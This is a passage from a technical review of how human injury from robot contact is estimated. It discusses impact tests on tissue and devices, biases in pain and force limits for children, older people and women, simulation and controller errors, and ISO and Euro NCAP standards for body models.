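Substitutes for single body parts allow many more tests. *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* (2016) describes a mechanical forearm that recoils from a blow as a relaxed human arm does. The researchers struck the device and a volunteer in matching tests and found very similar responses. They also had the LWR-III and an industrial robot, the EPSON PS3L, hit the device, and drew up speed limits intended to prevent mild bruises and cuts. The comparison with a living arm is rare and valuable, but it involved only one person. It tests whether the device reproduces the movement and force of an impact, and the link to bruises and cuts needs other evidence.

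Testing predictions of injury from sharp edges requires real tissue. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) used pig feet in place of human hands, and the small rear claws in place of fingers. Each foot was mounted on a pendulum that swung away freely when a second pendulum, representing a robot of 3 to 9 kilograms, struck the foot with an aluminium wedge, corner or sheet edge. They ran 720 impacts at 0.25 to 2 metres per second and examined the tissue for cuts and for damage to bone and tendon.

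With the heavier of two simulated human arms, the corner cut the skin in 63 per cent of impacts at speeds of up to 2 metres per second, 32 per cent at up to 1, and 17 per cent at up to 0.5. The wedge and the sheet edge caused no cuts at speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. Damage to bone or tendon was rare and did not occur at speeds of up to 1 metre per second. Injuring a foot that could swing away took more than twice the mass and speed needed to injure the clamped claws in the group's earlier tests.

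Kirschner and colleagues ran one of the few robot experiments in which researchers observed the injury itself. However, they used dead pig skin, which is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand. Many impacts left an imprint, but because dead tissue does not bruise, the researchers could not tell which imprints would have become bruises in a living hand. Their force sensor was reliable only up to 500 newtons, about the force at which most cuts began.

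None of these tests involves pulling. To study it, Peiros, Joyce and colleagues (2024), in *Haptic Shoulder for Rendering Biomechanically Accurate Joint Limits for Human-Robot Physical Interactions*, built an artificial shoulder whose motors resist when the arm nears the end of its range. They mounted it on a mannequin and had a Franka Panda robot move the arm while a sensor on the robot measured the resistance. The device can point in 71 per cent of all directions, compared with 52 per cent for a human upper arm, and misses only a small part of the human range. As in people, its limits depend on how the arm is twisted. It can raise the arm sideways to 90 degrees when the arm is turned inwards and to 165 degrees when it is turned outwards.

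Peiros and colleagues took the joint ranges from published averages and the resistance from tests on a biceps tendon, so their checks show that the device reproduces its own design data. They also scaled the torques down to protect users and robots, so the device cannot show how hard a robot would have to pull to do damage. Its axes line up when the arm is out to the side at 90 degrees, which blocks some movements in the position where forward dislocations commonly happen.

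### A test plan for the assessor

An assessor will rarely find a published test that matches the contact in question, and so has to plan one. For guidance, the assessor can draw on *Is My Model Good Enough?* (Hicks, Uchida and colleagues, 2015), which gives recommendations for validating musculoskeletal simulations and for verifying them, meaning checking that the software solves its equations correctly. Another source is V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that its committee considers general enough for other fields, according to ASME (2018). The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which could matter to makers of physiotherapy robots. Neither V&V 40 nor *Is My Model Good Enough?* sets one error limit for all models.

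Under V&V 40, the assessor starts by writing down the decision to be made and the model's role in it. "Can a pull of 100 newtons on the wrist dislocate a seated patient's shoulder in any position the robot can reach?" is specific enough to test, while "Is the robot safe?" is too vague. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that the demands on the model then depend on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how bad a wrong decision would be. The demands are high if the simulation is the only evidence that the pull is harmless, and lower if it only selects the ten worst arm positions for a test on a mechanical shoulder.

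For example, *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes a model of plates for broken ribs that engineers used for two purposes. A wrong decision would have been equally serious in both, but one purpose relied more heavily on the model. The engineers did all the checks at the level that the more demanding purpose required, and set the permitted error for each comparison according to its risk.

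The assessor should set the permitted error before seeing any results. If the simulated peak load must be within 30 per cent of the measured one, the OpenSim model of Imani Nejad and colleagues passes for walking, with an error of 12 per cent, and fails for squatting, with an error of 77 per cent. Someone who chose the criterion afterwards could have called the squat simulation good because its R² was 0.81, but R² hardly changes when a whole curve is too high. A model can be good enough for one question and useless for another, so the test should resemble the contact as closely as possible. For the pull on the wrist, the assessor could use a robot to pull volunteers gently in several positions, with electrodes on their shoulders, and compare the force, movement and muscle activity with the simulation.

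Next, the assessor varies every uncertain input. The table shows this for the 100-newton push on the palm, where the basic calculation gave a joint load of 775 newtons.

| Input | Values tried | Load on the elbow joint |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from elbow to push | 33 to 37 centimetres | 725 to 825 newtons |
| Moment arm of the bending muscles | 3.5 to 4.5 centimetres | 678 to 900 newtons |
| Pull of a tensed triceps | 0 to 200 newtons | 775 to 1,075 newtons |
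| All three together | Lowest and highest combination | 633 to 1,271 newtons |

Bracing has the largest effect here, so better data on how people brace would narrow the range more than a better measurement of the forearm. In a whole-body model, the important inputs are harder to guess. *Investigating sources for variability in volunteer kinematics in a braking maneuver* (Larsson, Iraeus and Davidsson, 2023) varied nerve delay, soft-tissue stiffness, muscle size and spinal curvature in SAFER HBM. Spinal curvature affected head and torso movement most, followed by muscle size, and an assessor who varied only height and weight would have missed both.

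Unfavourable values of all the inputs rarely occur together, so when there are many inputs it is better to draw their values at random in thousands of runs and see how often a high load results. Varying the inputs does not reveal errors in the model's structure, so the assessor can run more than one model to look for them. Curreli, Di Puccio and colleagues (2021) did this for an artificial knee in *Using Musculoskeletal Models to Estimate in vivo Total Knee Replacement Kinematics*, to see how differences between models affect the estimated movements and loads.

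The reported result should be a range that includes the model's permitted error. If the elbow model may underestimate the load by up to 30 per cent, a simulated 1,271 newtons could be a real load of 1,271 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1,820 newtons. If the lowest load known to injure an elbow in that position were 4,000 newtons, the push would pass easily. If it were 1,500 newtons, the basic estimate of 775 would look safe, but the top of the range would exceed 1,500. The assessor would then have to either measure more precisely how people brace or make the robot push less hard.

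## People, situations and robots for which the predictions fail

A range of simulated loads covers only the bodies, postures and robot movements that the assessor modelled. The simulation gives no warning when a case falls outside these, because a physics engine calculates a force for a sleeping toddler just as it does for a standing factory worker.

The force and pressure limits share this weakness, since they also come from tests on healthy adults, and some of the newer studies tested narrower groups than the older ones. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested only men, because too few women applied. The 37 participants were aged 19 to 32, and the study excluded anyone with diabetes, high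 blood pressure, a past stroke, asthma, or a disease of the muscles or bones. A robot in a nursing home would mostly meet people with at least one of these conditions. Pain thresholds vary widely even among healthy men. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, pain at the most sensitive place on the body began at 24 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 17.

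### A child can pass a check that an adult fails

In the chest strike, a 4-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second exerted 302 newtons on an adult, which exceeded the 280-newton limit. For a child who is 1.10 metres tall and weighs 18 kilograms, the chest's effective mass is 9.6 kilograms if it makes up the same share of body mass as in the adult. The spring formula then gives 266 newtons, which is within the limit, because a lighter body moves away sooner.

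The blow is still worse for the child. It pushes the child's chest back at 0.29 metres per second, compared with 0.09 for an adult's. It also compresses the child's chest, which is about 14 centimetres deep, by 7.6 per cent of its depth, compared with 5.3 per cent for an adult chest 23 centimetres deep. Children's ribs also bend more easily. If the child's chest is half as stiff, the force drops to 188 newtons but the compression rises to 10.7 per cent. Assessors should not rely on the force limit for a body in which compression rises as force falls.

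A steady push is even more dangerous. According to the balance formula, 57 newtons at chest height will topple an adult who does not step. For the child, whose chest is 0.8 metres above the floor and whose centre of pressure can shift 5 centimetres, 11 newtons is enough.

*Development of Dual-Arm Human Companion Robots That Can Dance* judges a robot meant to teach kindergarten children to dance against adult pain limits. The developers had the robot's arm strike a desk-mounted force sensor 20 times, reported an average peak of 94.6 newtons, and judged this to be below human pain thresholds. But an average hides the hardest blows, which matter most in a safety test. This average also exceeds the thresholds that Behrens and colleagues found for blunt impacts on adults at the temple (90 newtons), the jaw muscle (68) and the base of the neck (74). The fixed sensor probably exaggerated the force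 on a child who can recoil, so the robot may still be harmless, but the comparison does not establish that.

Predictions for children can also overstate the danger. Paez-Granados and Billard conclude from their collision model that a robot hitting the head at 0.15 metres per second would concuss a child under 18 kilograms. Toddlers bump into furniture faster than that every day, usually without a concussion, and the child dummy in the same study registered a Head Injury Criterion of only 10 at 1 metre per second. For the chest, the predictions probably understate the danger. The only serious chest injuries on record for young children are rib fractures, but soft ribs can transmit a blow to the organs without breaking.

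### Bones weaken with age, but pain thresholds stay put

According to Paez-Granados and Billard, the risk of a fracture is 1.68 times the usual level for men over 70 and 1.89 times for women over 70. Their adult dummy's shin had an 8 per cent risk of fracture at 1 metre per second, which would rise to 13 to 15 per cent in these older groups. The hip weakens more with age. In cadaver tests that imitate a sideways fall, the top of the thigh bone breaks at roughly 7,000 newtons in young adults and at about half that in elderly people.

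Testing older volunteers would not correct the pain limits for weaker bones. In *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, people aged 50 to 70 were no more sensitive to pressure than people in their early twenties. The younger group was more sensitive at the neck and, among women, also at the back. *Pain Processing in Older Adults and Its Association with Prefrontal Characteristics* likewise reports no significant effect of age on the response to pressure within an older group, although women responded more strongly than men. The gap between the force that causes pain and the force that breaks bone therefore shrinks with age, and a limit set at the onset of pain becomes less protective. An assessor who compares a body model's loads with the strength of young bone also underestimates the risk to older people. This error is possible wherever a fracture force or risk curve has no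 stated age.

People typically lose a third or more of their muscle strength by the age of 80. Their reactions also slow, but slower reflexes matter less than slower decisions to step. The muscle response that steadies a standing person starts perhaps 10 to 20 milliseconds later in old age. In 20 milliseconds, a push of 140 newtons adds about 0.04 metres per second to the speed of a 75-kilogram body, an eighth of the sudden change that a standing person can absorb without stepping. If the person decides to step 0.2 seconds later than a young adult would, the push adds 0.37 metres per second during the delay, which exceeds that limit.

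### Women modelled as small men

Scaling a model of a 1.75-metre man down to a 1.62-metre woman gives her 79 per cent of his torque, but Roy and colleagues found that women's twisting strength at the shoulder was 46 per cent of men's. The table converts these strengths into the backward pull on the wrist that a person can resist with the upper arm out to the side and the forearm upright, the position in which shoulders tend to dislocate.

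| Person | Twisting strength | Pull at the wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Average man, measured | 45.2 newton-metres | 181 newtons |
| Woman scaled from that man | 35.9 | 143 |
| Average woman, measured | 20.7 | 83 |
| The same woman after losing a third of her strength | 13.8 | 55 |

ISO/TS 15066 allows 160 newtons on the lower arm. A robot could overpower an average woman at about half that force, but the scaled model would greatly overestimate the force needed. The model also overestimates how much her muscles compress a joint when she braces it, because it makes them stronger than they are. The assessor can check for this error by calculating the model's maximum push in a few postures and comparing the results with strength measured in women.

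The pain limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed are similarly biased because they assume a mostly male workforce. When the team pressed a hard block into the shin or pelvic bone, their fitted threshold for men was more than three times the threshold for women, though only 11 people took part in that test.

### Pregnancy, old injuries and implants

The published evidence on robots and pregnant women is little more than a remark by Paez-Granados and Billard that the belly is at the height of many robots. A fall or a blow to the belly can detach the placenta while leaving hardly a mark on the skin. ISO/TS 15066 permits 110 newtons on the abdomen for lasting contact and 220 for an impact, but these limits come from people who were not pregnant. The common body models have no womb, and their output gives no sign of the omission. Both the limits and the models probably err towards rating contact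 as safe, and an assessor will notice this only by listing who is likely to be near the robot.

Old injuries, such as a damaged shoulder socket, lower the load that a joint can bear without changing how the person looks or moves. An artificial hip can slip out of its socket when the leg bends far and turns inwards, which is why surgeons often warn patients against low chairs. A robot that leans someone forward to help them out of such a chair bends the hip further. A standard body model uses the same joint limits for everybody, so its hip will move through the dangerous angle without resistance. The assessor can check for this danger by marking the angles that surgeons forbid and seeing whether the simulated joint reaches them. The contact force may stay small throughout, so comparing it with the force limits would not reveal the danger.

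### Seated, lying, crouching and turned bodies

Most of the volunteers in the tests by Behrens and colleagues stood upright and relaxed, with the body part strapped in place. In the tests by Han and colleagues, volunteers sat for blows to the upper arm, and for blows to the thigh they stood holding a support to avoid being knocked over. None of these positions resembles that of a patient in bed or a mechanic under a table.

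Lying down changes the load because the body cannot recoil. If the 4-kilogram arm hits the face at 1 metre per second, the spring formula gives 396 newtons when the head is free and 548 newtons when it is on a hard floor. The force limit is the better guide here because the Head Injury Criterion falls as the force rises. A simulation that reports only this criterion would make the impact on the floor look safer.

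If a person is crouching, the assessor may use the limit for the wrong body part. A walking robot's leg normally hits a shin, for which ISO/TS 15066 allows 260 newtons in an impact. If the person is kneeling, the leg hits the face, for which the limit is 65 newtons. The assessor can find this error by drawing the robot's path through a picture of a crouching person.

A person who turns away from a robot exposes parts of the body that nobody has tested. None of the 29 body locations used to set the limits is on the side of the ribcage, and Behrens and colleagues warn that the values apply only to the tested spots, not to whole regions. They did not test the side of the neck, but estimated its threshold by multiplying the temple's threshold by 1.2. For lasting blunt contact, this gives about 70 newtons, less than half the 150-newton limit in ISO/TS 15066.

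Posture can also cause a model to overestimate the risk of injury, as in the squats for which the OpenSim model greatly overestimated the load on the knee.

### Carrying, startled, asleep, resisting

Contact-force limits do not cover the load on a person's back when a robot drops its side of a shared object, because the robot is then touching nothing and there is no contact force to compare with the limit. Suppose a robot and a person carry a 20-kilogram box between them. The person's half weighs 98 newtons and acts 40 centimetres in front of the lowest joint of the spine. Back muscles that pull 5 centimetres behind that joint need about 780 newtons to balance it. If the robot loses its grip and the person holds on to the whole box, whose centre is 60 centimetres away, the muscles need about 2,350 newtons. A body model can calculate this load, but only if the assessor thinks to simulate the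 drop. In *COACT* (2026), a Unitree G1 lifted, carried and set down objects with three human partners. It succeeded in 84 per cent of trials in simulation and 77 per cent of 120 real trials, so 28 real trials failed.

Some injuries happen without any contact with the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a fast, close approach can trigger an involuntary startle, and a startled person may jump back into a table edge. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events with humanoids from papers, company reports and online videos, and classed eight of them as startle reactions. A simulated person cannot be startled unless it perceives the robot, and the network that controls Zuo and colleagues' simulated walker has no input describing an approaching machine. Volunteers flinching during a rehearsal would be a sign of this risk.

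The right model for a sleeping person has its muscles switched off, which simplifies the mechanics, but a sleeping person does not move away from pressure. Nurses have long used a pressure of about 0.4 newtons per square centimetre, lasting for hours, as a rough warning level for skin damage. A limp 2-kilogram robot forearm resting on 20 square centimetres of a patient exerts about 1 newton per square centimetre. The pressure limit for the breastbone is more than 100 times that, but it is based on tests that lasted seconds.

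A person who resists being moved, such as a confused patient, loads their own joints with muscle force that the least-effort rule leaves out, so the model underestimates the load on those joints. This failure is easier to detect than most because resistance also raises the force on the robot's hand. A measured force well above the simulated force for the same movement suggests that the person is resisting.

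Neither method covers repeated light contact. Behrens and colleagues struck their volunteers every five seconds and cite studies in which such repetition had no clear effect on the pain threshold, but those were short series of blows in one session. A robot that nudges a co-worker every 30 seconds does so 960 times in an eight-hour shift, and the simulated muscles do not tire. If the prediction is too favourable, the first evidence may be soreness at the end of the shift.

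### What stands behind the person

A wall behind the person adds only about 5 per cent to the force of the chest strike. It matters more if it stops the person from stepping back or if their head hits it. The tip of a rigid 1.7-metre pole that topples from upright hits the floor at 7 metres per second. People fold as they fall, which slows the head, but the head can still hit a table or the floor much faster than the robot's hand hit the chest.

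A protective step can fail on stairs because a foot that steps back over the edge has to drop about another 17 centimetres. That takes almost 0.2 seconds in free fall, and the body keeps tipping during that time. A controller trained to walk on a level floor has not been trained for this, so the simulation is likely to underestimate the risk of a fall. The force limits miss this risk too, because they do not cover falls. An assessor can check for the problem by adding the real room's steps and chairs to the simulation and seeing whether a body that recovered on a level floor now falls.

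### A simulated person who has only learned to walk

Whether a simulated person falls can depend on the controller more than on the push. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) compares two controllers for the same muscle-driven body. One uses reflexes tuned by an optimisation algorithm, and the other adds a learned correction to reflexes. The body walked steadily under both until it received a backward push of 75 or 100 newtons. With the tuned reflexes, it did not regain a stable gait, and the simulation ended after about 4.5 seconds. With the learned controller, it kept walking to the end of the 25-second test. The learned controller also kept the body walking when the researchers weakened its muscles, whereas the tuned reflexes were stable only at full strength. Assessors would therefore judge the same push dangerous or harmless depending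 on which controller they used.

Controllers can also go wrong in undisturbed walking. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) describes a controller that drives every muscle separately. As walking speed changed, some of its movements and loads changed in the opposite direction to those of real people. There is little reason to trust the reaction of a controller with such errors to a grabbed wrist or a blocked foot. Controlling muscles in groups reduced large deviations from 23 to 7. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) presents a controller that produces human-like sprinting, but lists human-like responses to disturbances and the altered movements of patients and older adults as goals still to reach.

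The obvious remedy is to train models on real reactions, and *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) shows that this is feasible. The researchers recorded how a person kept their balance when a treadmill suddenly moved backwards, then trained a simulated person to reproduce the response. The model has 18 muscles and moves only in the plane of walking, so it cannot simulate someone being pushed sideways or twisted by the arm. Recordings of reactions to these contacts, which robot assessors need most, are still missing.

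A simulation underestimates the danger from the robot if the body model's controller recovers its balance too well, and overestimates it if the model falls too easily. An easy test is to repeat the run with a different controller. If the verdict changes, the result is inconclusive. The force limits avoid this error because they do not depend on a simulated reaction, but they also do not account for the fall.

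### A robot that moves as simulated but pushes differently

*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows on a Unitree G1 that a neural network trained in simulation to control a robot can produce the intended movement on the real robot but the wrong forces. One cause is that simulators simplify the motors, especially their friction under load and their torque limits. Another is that simulated contact forces depend heavily on the robot's exact position. In the team's MuJoCo model, raising the robot by 2 millimetres roughly halved the force under its foot. A simulation that starts with the robot's hand already resting on a patient should be similarly sensitive to small changes in the hand's position.

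Fey and colleagues then trained a correction for the simulated motors on 6.5 minutes of recorded walking. Policies trained with it pulled on a force gauge with 43 per cent less error. Without the correction, a policy trained to jump higher failed on landing, probably because it had learned to exploit faults in the simulated motors. Simulated forces can be too high or too low, and video will not reveal the error because the movement looks right, so the assessor has to compare motor torques and contact forces. Measuring the particular robot helps a great deal. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, an estimator trained on 25,000 force readings per finger had an average error of 0.25 newtons, whereas the simulated finger was off by 5.3 newtons.

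Besides motors, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists play in the gears, delayed responses, and wrong surface stiffness and friction as sources of the gap. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a humanoid moved a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so the simulation did not show that the robot pressed on it hard enough to tip a real one. A simulation in which the patient cannot slide or tip would miss forces in the same way. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, perhaps a third of what a person of its height weighs, and the robot replayed a recorded movement without adjusting to the mannequin.

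He and colleagues also simulated a patient whose upper arm reuses the values they had fitted to the manikin's forearm, and they caution that real tissue may differ from the manikin's. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), a G1 trained entirely in simulation completed only 31 of 50 physical interactions with a human partner. The success rate does not measure how hard the robot pushed in the 19 failures.

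The main advantage of the established check is that it measures contact on the real robot, which avoids all of these errors. An assessor who instead calculates the force from the robot's nominal speed and mass loses this advantage.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a simulation is overconfident. The robot's software predicts a lower bound that the real safety margin should fall below in, say, at most 5 per cent of trials. If the margin falls below it in 10 of 100 trials, something in the model is probably wrong, because chance alone would rarely produce that many.

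### Tools in the robot's hand

A screwdriver lengthens the robot's arm, and one might expect the faster tip to hit harder. Suppose the arm swings about the shoulder at a rotational speed ω and has a rotational inertia I. At a distance r from the shoulder, the speed is ω·r and the effective mass is I ÷ r². In the spring formula for a trapped body part, the distance cancels out:

force = ω·r·√(k·I ÷ r²) = ω·√(k·I)

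A light tool makes the tip both faster and lighter, so the peak force stays the same, but the contact area changes. A force of 50 newtons is within the force limit for the hand, but on a tip of 0.1 square centimetres it produces a pressure of 500 newtons per square centimetre, far above the pressure limit.

A musculoskeletal model gives the same joint loads whether or not the robot is holding a screwdriver, so it can underestimate the injury. The standards do not cover this case either, because their pressure limits apply to contact areas of about 1 square centimetre or more, and for edges they only advise integrators to avoid them. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) reports injury data from 351 impacts on pig claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks. The researchers dropped aluminium wedges, corners and sheet edges with masses of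 up to 8 kilograms at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. Slaughterhouses treat pig skin with heat, which toughens it, while chicken skin is thinner than the skin on the back of a human hand, so the true tolerance of a hand plausibly lies between the two. An assessor can use these data to set a speed for a given tool and effective mass, but only for trapped hands.

### A robot losing its balance

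Of the 126 events in Wen's collection, 18 were falls of a humanoid onto a person, the most frequent type. Another 15 were strikes by an arm or the trunk. Wen describes a typical sequence for these, in which the trunk jerks to recover and the arm swings too fast while someone is within reach. Half of the events come from online videos, so the proportions are a poor guide to real frequencies. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it makes any test of a robot in normal operation less reliable. If an arm that works at 1 metre per second swings at 3 to save the robot from falling, the force predicted by the spring formula triples. Stopping the motors does not help, because a two-legged robot without power falls over.

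Wen also found that in about 73 per cent of the accidents at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a jerking trunk, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. An assessor who simulates one fault at a time will miss these combinations. Assessments based on either the body model or the force limits will then underestimate the risk of injury, unless the assessor uses the speeds of the recovery movement. The clearest sign of an underestimate is that joint speeds in the robot's logs exceed those in the assessment.

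Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, simulated 1,300 falls of a 42-kilogram humanoid after pushes, power cuts, trips and slips. The impacts clustered on the outer limbs, the hips and the sides of the trunk, which matched the damage on scrapped robots. This supports the simulation's predictions of which parts hit the ground, but damage marks do not measure force. When a 5-kilogram weight was dropped from 1 metre, a 12-millimetre layer of the team's padding, which stiffens on impact, cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. Both figures come from a rigid force sensor, so they do not show the force on a person.

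Falling more skilfully protects the robot, but not necessarily a bystander. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force with the ground by 68 per cent compared with a policy that kept trying to walk. The robot often turned and stretched out an arm to absorb the energy, and that arm may hit a person standing nearby before it hits the ground.

### Software that changes after the assessment

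A new control policy may change the forces a humanoid exerts on a person, even though the robot's mass and shape stay the same. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) mapped the pressure on a person hugged by a G1 robot under different controllers. The paper's own controller kept the pressure moderate, even when the robot was misaligned with the person, while others produced sharp local peaks.

Even a small or unintended change in a robot's behavior can make an injury estimate out of date. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) trained a robot in simulation to help people stand up. On a manikin, its arms did not reliably rise high enough, so the team retrained it on five demonstrations lasting six and a half minutes in total before letting it help a person. Any injury estimate made before the retraining would have been for a policy the robot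 no longer used.

After a robot's software changes, injury predictions may be too high or too low, and only new measurements can show which. Earlier force measurements go out of date just as simulations do, unless a certified safety function limits force and speed whatever the control policy commands. The simplest sign that an assessment may be out of date is a software version different from the one assessed. But a maker can also change the robot's behaviour without changing the policy, for example by altering the stiffness of the joint controllers, so the assessment should record the version of every controller. Repeating the same few impacts on an instrumented dummy after each update would show whether the forces have changed.

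## Using the estimate in a safety assessment

An injury estimate matters when it changes a decision, such as how fast a robot may move near people. Engineers usually make such decisions using ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. The assessor records what the machine is for, who will be near it and how people could foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards and estimates the severity and probability of harm from each. If a risk is too high, engineers first try to reduce it by changing the design, for example by making the arm lighter. If that is not enough, they add safeguards such as a force limit, and they rely on warnings last. The assessor repeats the estimate after every change.

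ISO 12100 does not specify how to estimate severity, so a simulation can help with this. It can also help identify hazards by finding postures in which a seemingly harmless push loads a joint heavily.

The severity estimate affects how reliable the robot's safety functions have to be. Under ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for control systems, the assessor sets a required performance level from a to e based on whether the possible injury is slight or serious, how often people are exposed, and whether they can get out of the way. Rating the injury serious instead of slight raises the level by two steps, for example from b to d. A function at level b may fail dangerously up to ten times in a million hours, and one at level d less than once. If a body model shows that a pull could dislocate a shoulder, the function that limits the pull may have to be ten times as reliable.

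### Factories, hospitals and town squares

A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over ISO 12100 where the two differ. For industrial robots, that standard is ISO 10218. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. The second part, which contains the table of limits, excludes healthcare, consumer products, service robots to which the public has access, and lifting or transporting people. The limits therefore formally apply to a humanoid that carries boxes in a factory, but not to the same robot when it dances at a festival or lifts a patient.

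ISO 10218 fits a humanoid poorly even in the factory. The final draft of its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, meaning a robot with its tool, task and workplace, can be collaborative. An assessor must therefore cover several applications for a humanoid that changes jobs several times a day. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* adds that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

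ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for industrial robots that balance actively, is meant to close that gap. It was a working draft in June 2025 and had reached the committee-draft stage a year later. National standards bodies still have to vote on a public draft, so publication before late 2027 seems unlikely. The scope excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and any use outside industry. If staff steered the robot in Xinjiang, as the parents complained, it would be outside the scope on both counts.

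ISO 13482 covers robots used among the public. It dates from 2014, when, according to BSI, there was little practical experience with service robots. The final draft of a new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in the approval phase in June 2026. An earlier draft with the same title (2024) has clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction, robots that become unstable in a collision, and joint injuries from assistance that exceeds the range of motion. The pull on the wrist could cause such a joint injury, but that clause is in the chapter on wearable robots, so it would not apply to a humanoid that pulls someone's arm.

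The same draft sets no requirements for transporting people, according to ISO, and the new edition excludes medical applications. A humanoid that carries a care home resident to the bathroom may therefore have no robot standard written for its main task. ISO has also begun a general standard for both industrial and service robots. The scope of its January 2026 working draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, describes service robots as usable with people of any age or ability, including those for whom the existing limits have the least evidence.

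In the European Union, makers do not have to follow these standards, but doing so makes it easier to show that they comply with the law. ISO (2025) describes the European edition of ISO 10218-2 as one voluntary means of meeting the Machinery Directive. Makers who follow its normative clauses are presumed to comply, within the standard's scope, but the table of limits is in an informative annex. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a risk assessment and a technical file with the supporting calculations and test results. Makers also have to adapt protection against dangerous contact to whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it. If a self-learning system performs a safety function, an independent body has to check the machine.

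None of these documents mentions human body models in its clause headings or published scope. The regulation does not mention them either, but it does not rule them out, and a maker can include a simulation in the technical file as a calculation. In a factory, a simulation can support the risk assessment, but the integrator still has to measure the contact. A maker whose robot is outside every standard has to argue from the risk assessment itself, so a simulation may matter more there, although the evidence supporting simulations is weakest for these robots.

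### What a body model may decide about a car

The nearest precedent comes from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers but is not a regulator. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that Euro NCAP's 2026 tests include simulations because real crashes involve a wider range of people and conditions than the earlier tests did. Car makers earn points for simulations with dummy models, and they also submit simulations with a certified finite-element model of the human body.

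Euro NCAP's *Qualification Procedure for Human Body Models* (2026) requires a model to represent a man of about 1.75 metres and 77 kilograms and to reproduce earlier tests on cadavers. It lists 19 sets of these tests, 17 of which currently have a minimum score. Software gives each point on the simulated curve a score of 1 if it is within one standard deviation of the average cadaver curve, 0 if it is more than two away, and a proportional score in between. The software then calculates a second score the same way after shifting points along the simulated curve to align it as closely as possible with the average.

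The second score must be at least 0.88 for some movements of the head and hip, but only 0.10 for a medium-speed blow to the abdomen. Euro NCAP based these minimums mainly on what existing models could achieve, and it aims to raise them by 2029. Several models score very low on a test of a sideways blow to the shoulder at 1.5 metres per second, a speed a humanoid's arm can easily reach. Euro NCAP is still investigating the low scores. A certified model could therefore be unreliable for predicting the effects of a kick in the stomach or a bump in a corridor.

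Each certificate applies to one version of one model. Euro NCAP's *Certificate of Qualification* (2025) for GHBMC M50-OS v2.4, a model submitted by Wake Forest University School of Medicine, also specifies the simulation software version and the units. The dummy maker Humanetics received a second *Certificate of Qualification* (2025) for its HBM-Connect 50M. Users may make small adjustments to the mesh and contact settings if two repeated cadaver simulations still score within 0.1 of the original result. They may move the arms and legs, but any other change of posture requires full requalification. If the same rule applied to robots, an assessor who bent a standing model forward over a bed would have to requalify it.

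Results from the certified models do not yet affect a car's safety rating. Euro NCAP's *Human Body Model Simulation for Frontal Impacts* (2026) states that the models predict movement well but are not a standard tool for predicting chest injuries, and that Euro NCAP uses the results only for research. Yet under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026), a car maker that submits no results can earn only half the points for virtual tests, and so loses up to 2.5 of the 40 points for frontal crashes. Euro NCAP plans to start assessing the risk of rib fractures from simulated strain in 2029. Regulators are no further along. GlobalAutoRegs' *EqOP Virtual Crash Testing* reports that in February 2026 a United Nations task force was still discussing when body models would be ready and listing the missing data for each body region.

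Body models already help determine how one pedestrian test is set up, although the score still comes from the test itself. Some cars have a bonnet that springs up when sensors detect a pedestrian, which leaves more room between the head and the engine. The laboratory tests the bonnet in its raised position only if the maker shows, with physical tests and simulations, that the system detects pedestrians of different sizes and that the bonnet rises in time. Euro NCAP's *Pedestrian Human Model Certification* (2026) accepts only certified models for the simulations, in sizes that include a six-year-old child. Without a certified model, the laboratory tests the bonnet in its lowered position. Certification covers only how the body moves and when the head hits the car. Simplified bodies without a full skeleton are also eligible, so a similar scheme for robots could probably include musculoskeletal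 models.

Euro NCAP also guards against adjusting a prediction after the test. Carmakers may use simulations or their own tests to predict the dummy readings in full-scale crashes, but Euro NCAP must receive the predictions before any test preparation begins. It accepts a prediction if the test result is within a set tolerance. For a Head Injury Criterion, which earns full points at 500 and none at 700, the tolerance is about 17. A prediction of 600 stands if the test gives 610, but if the test gives 640, the car is rated on 640. A robot assessor could copy this rule with almost no extra work by filing the predicted force and movement before anyone switches the robot on.

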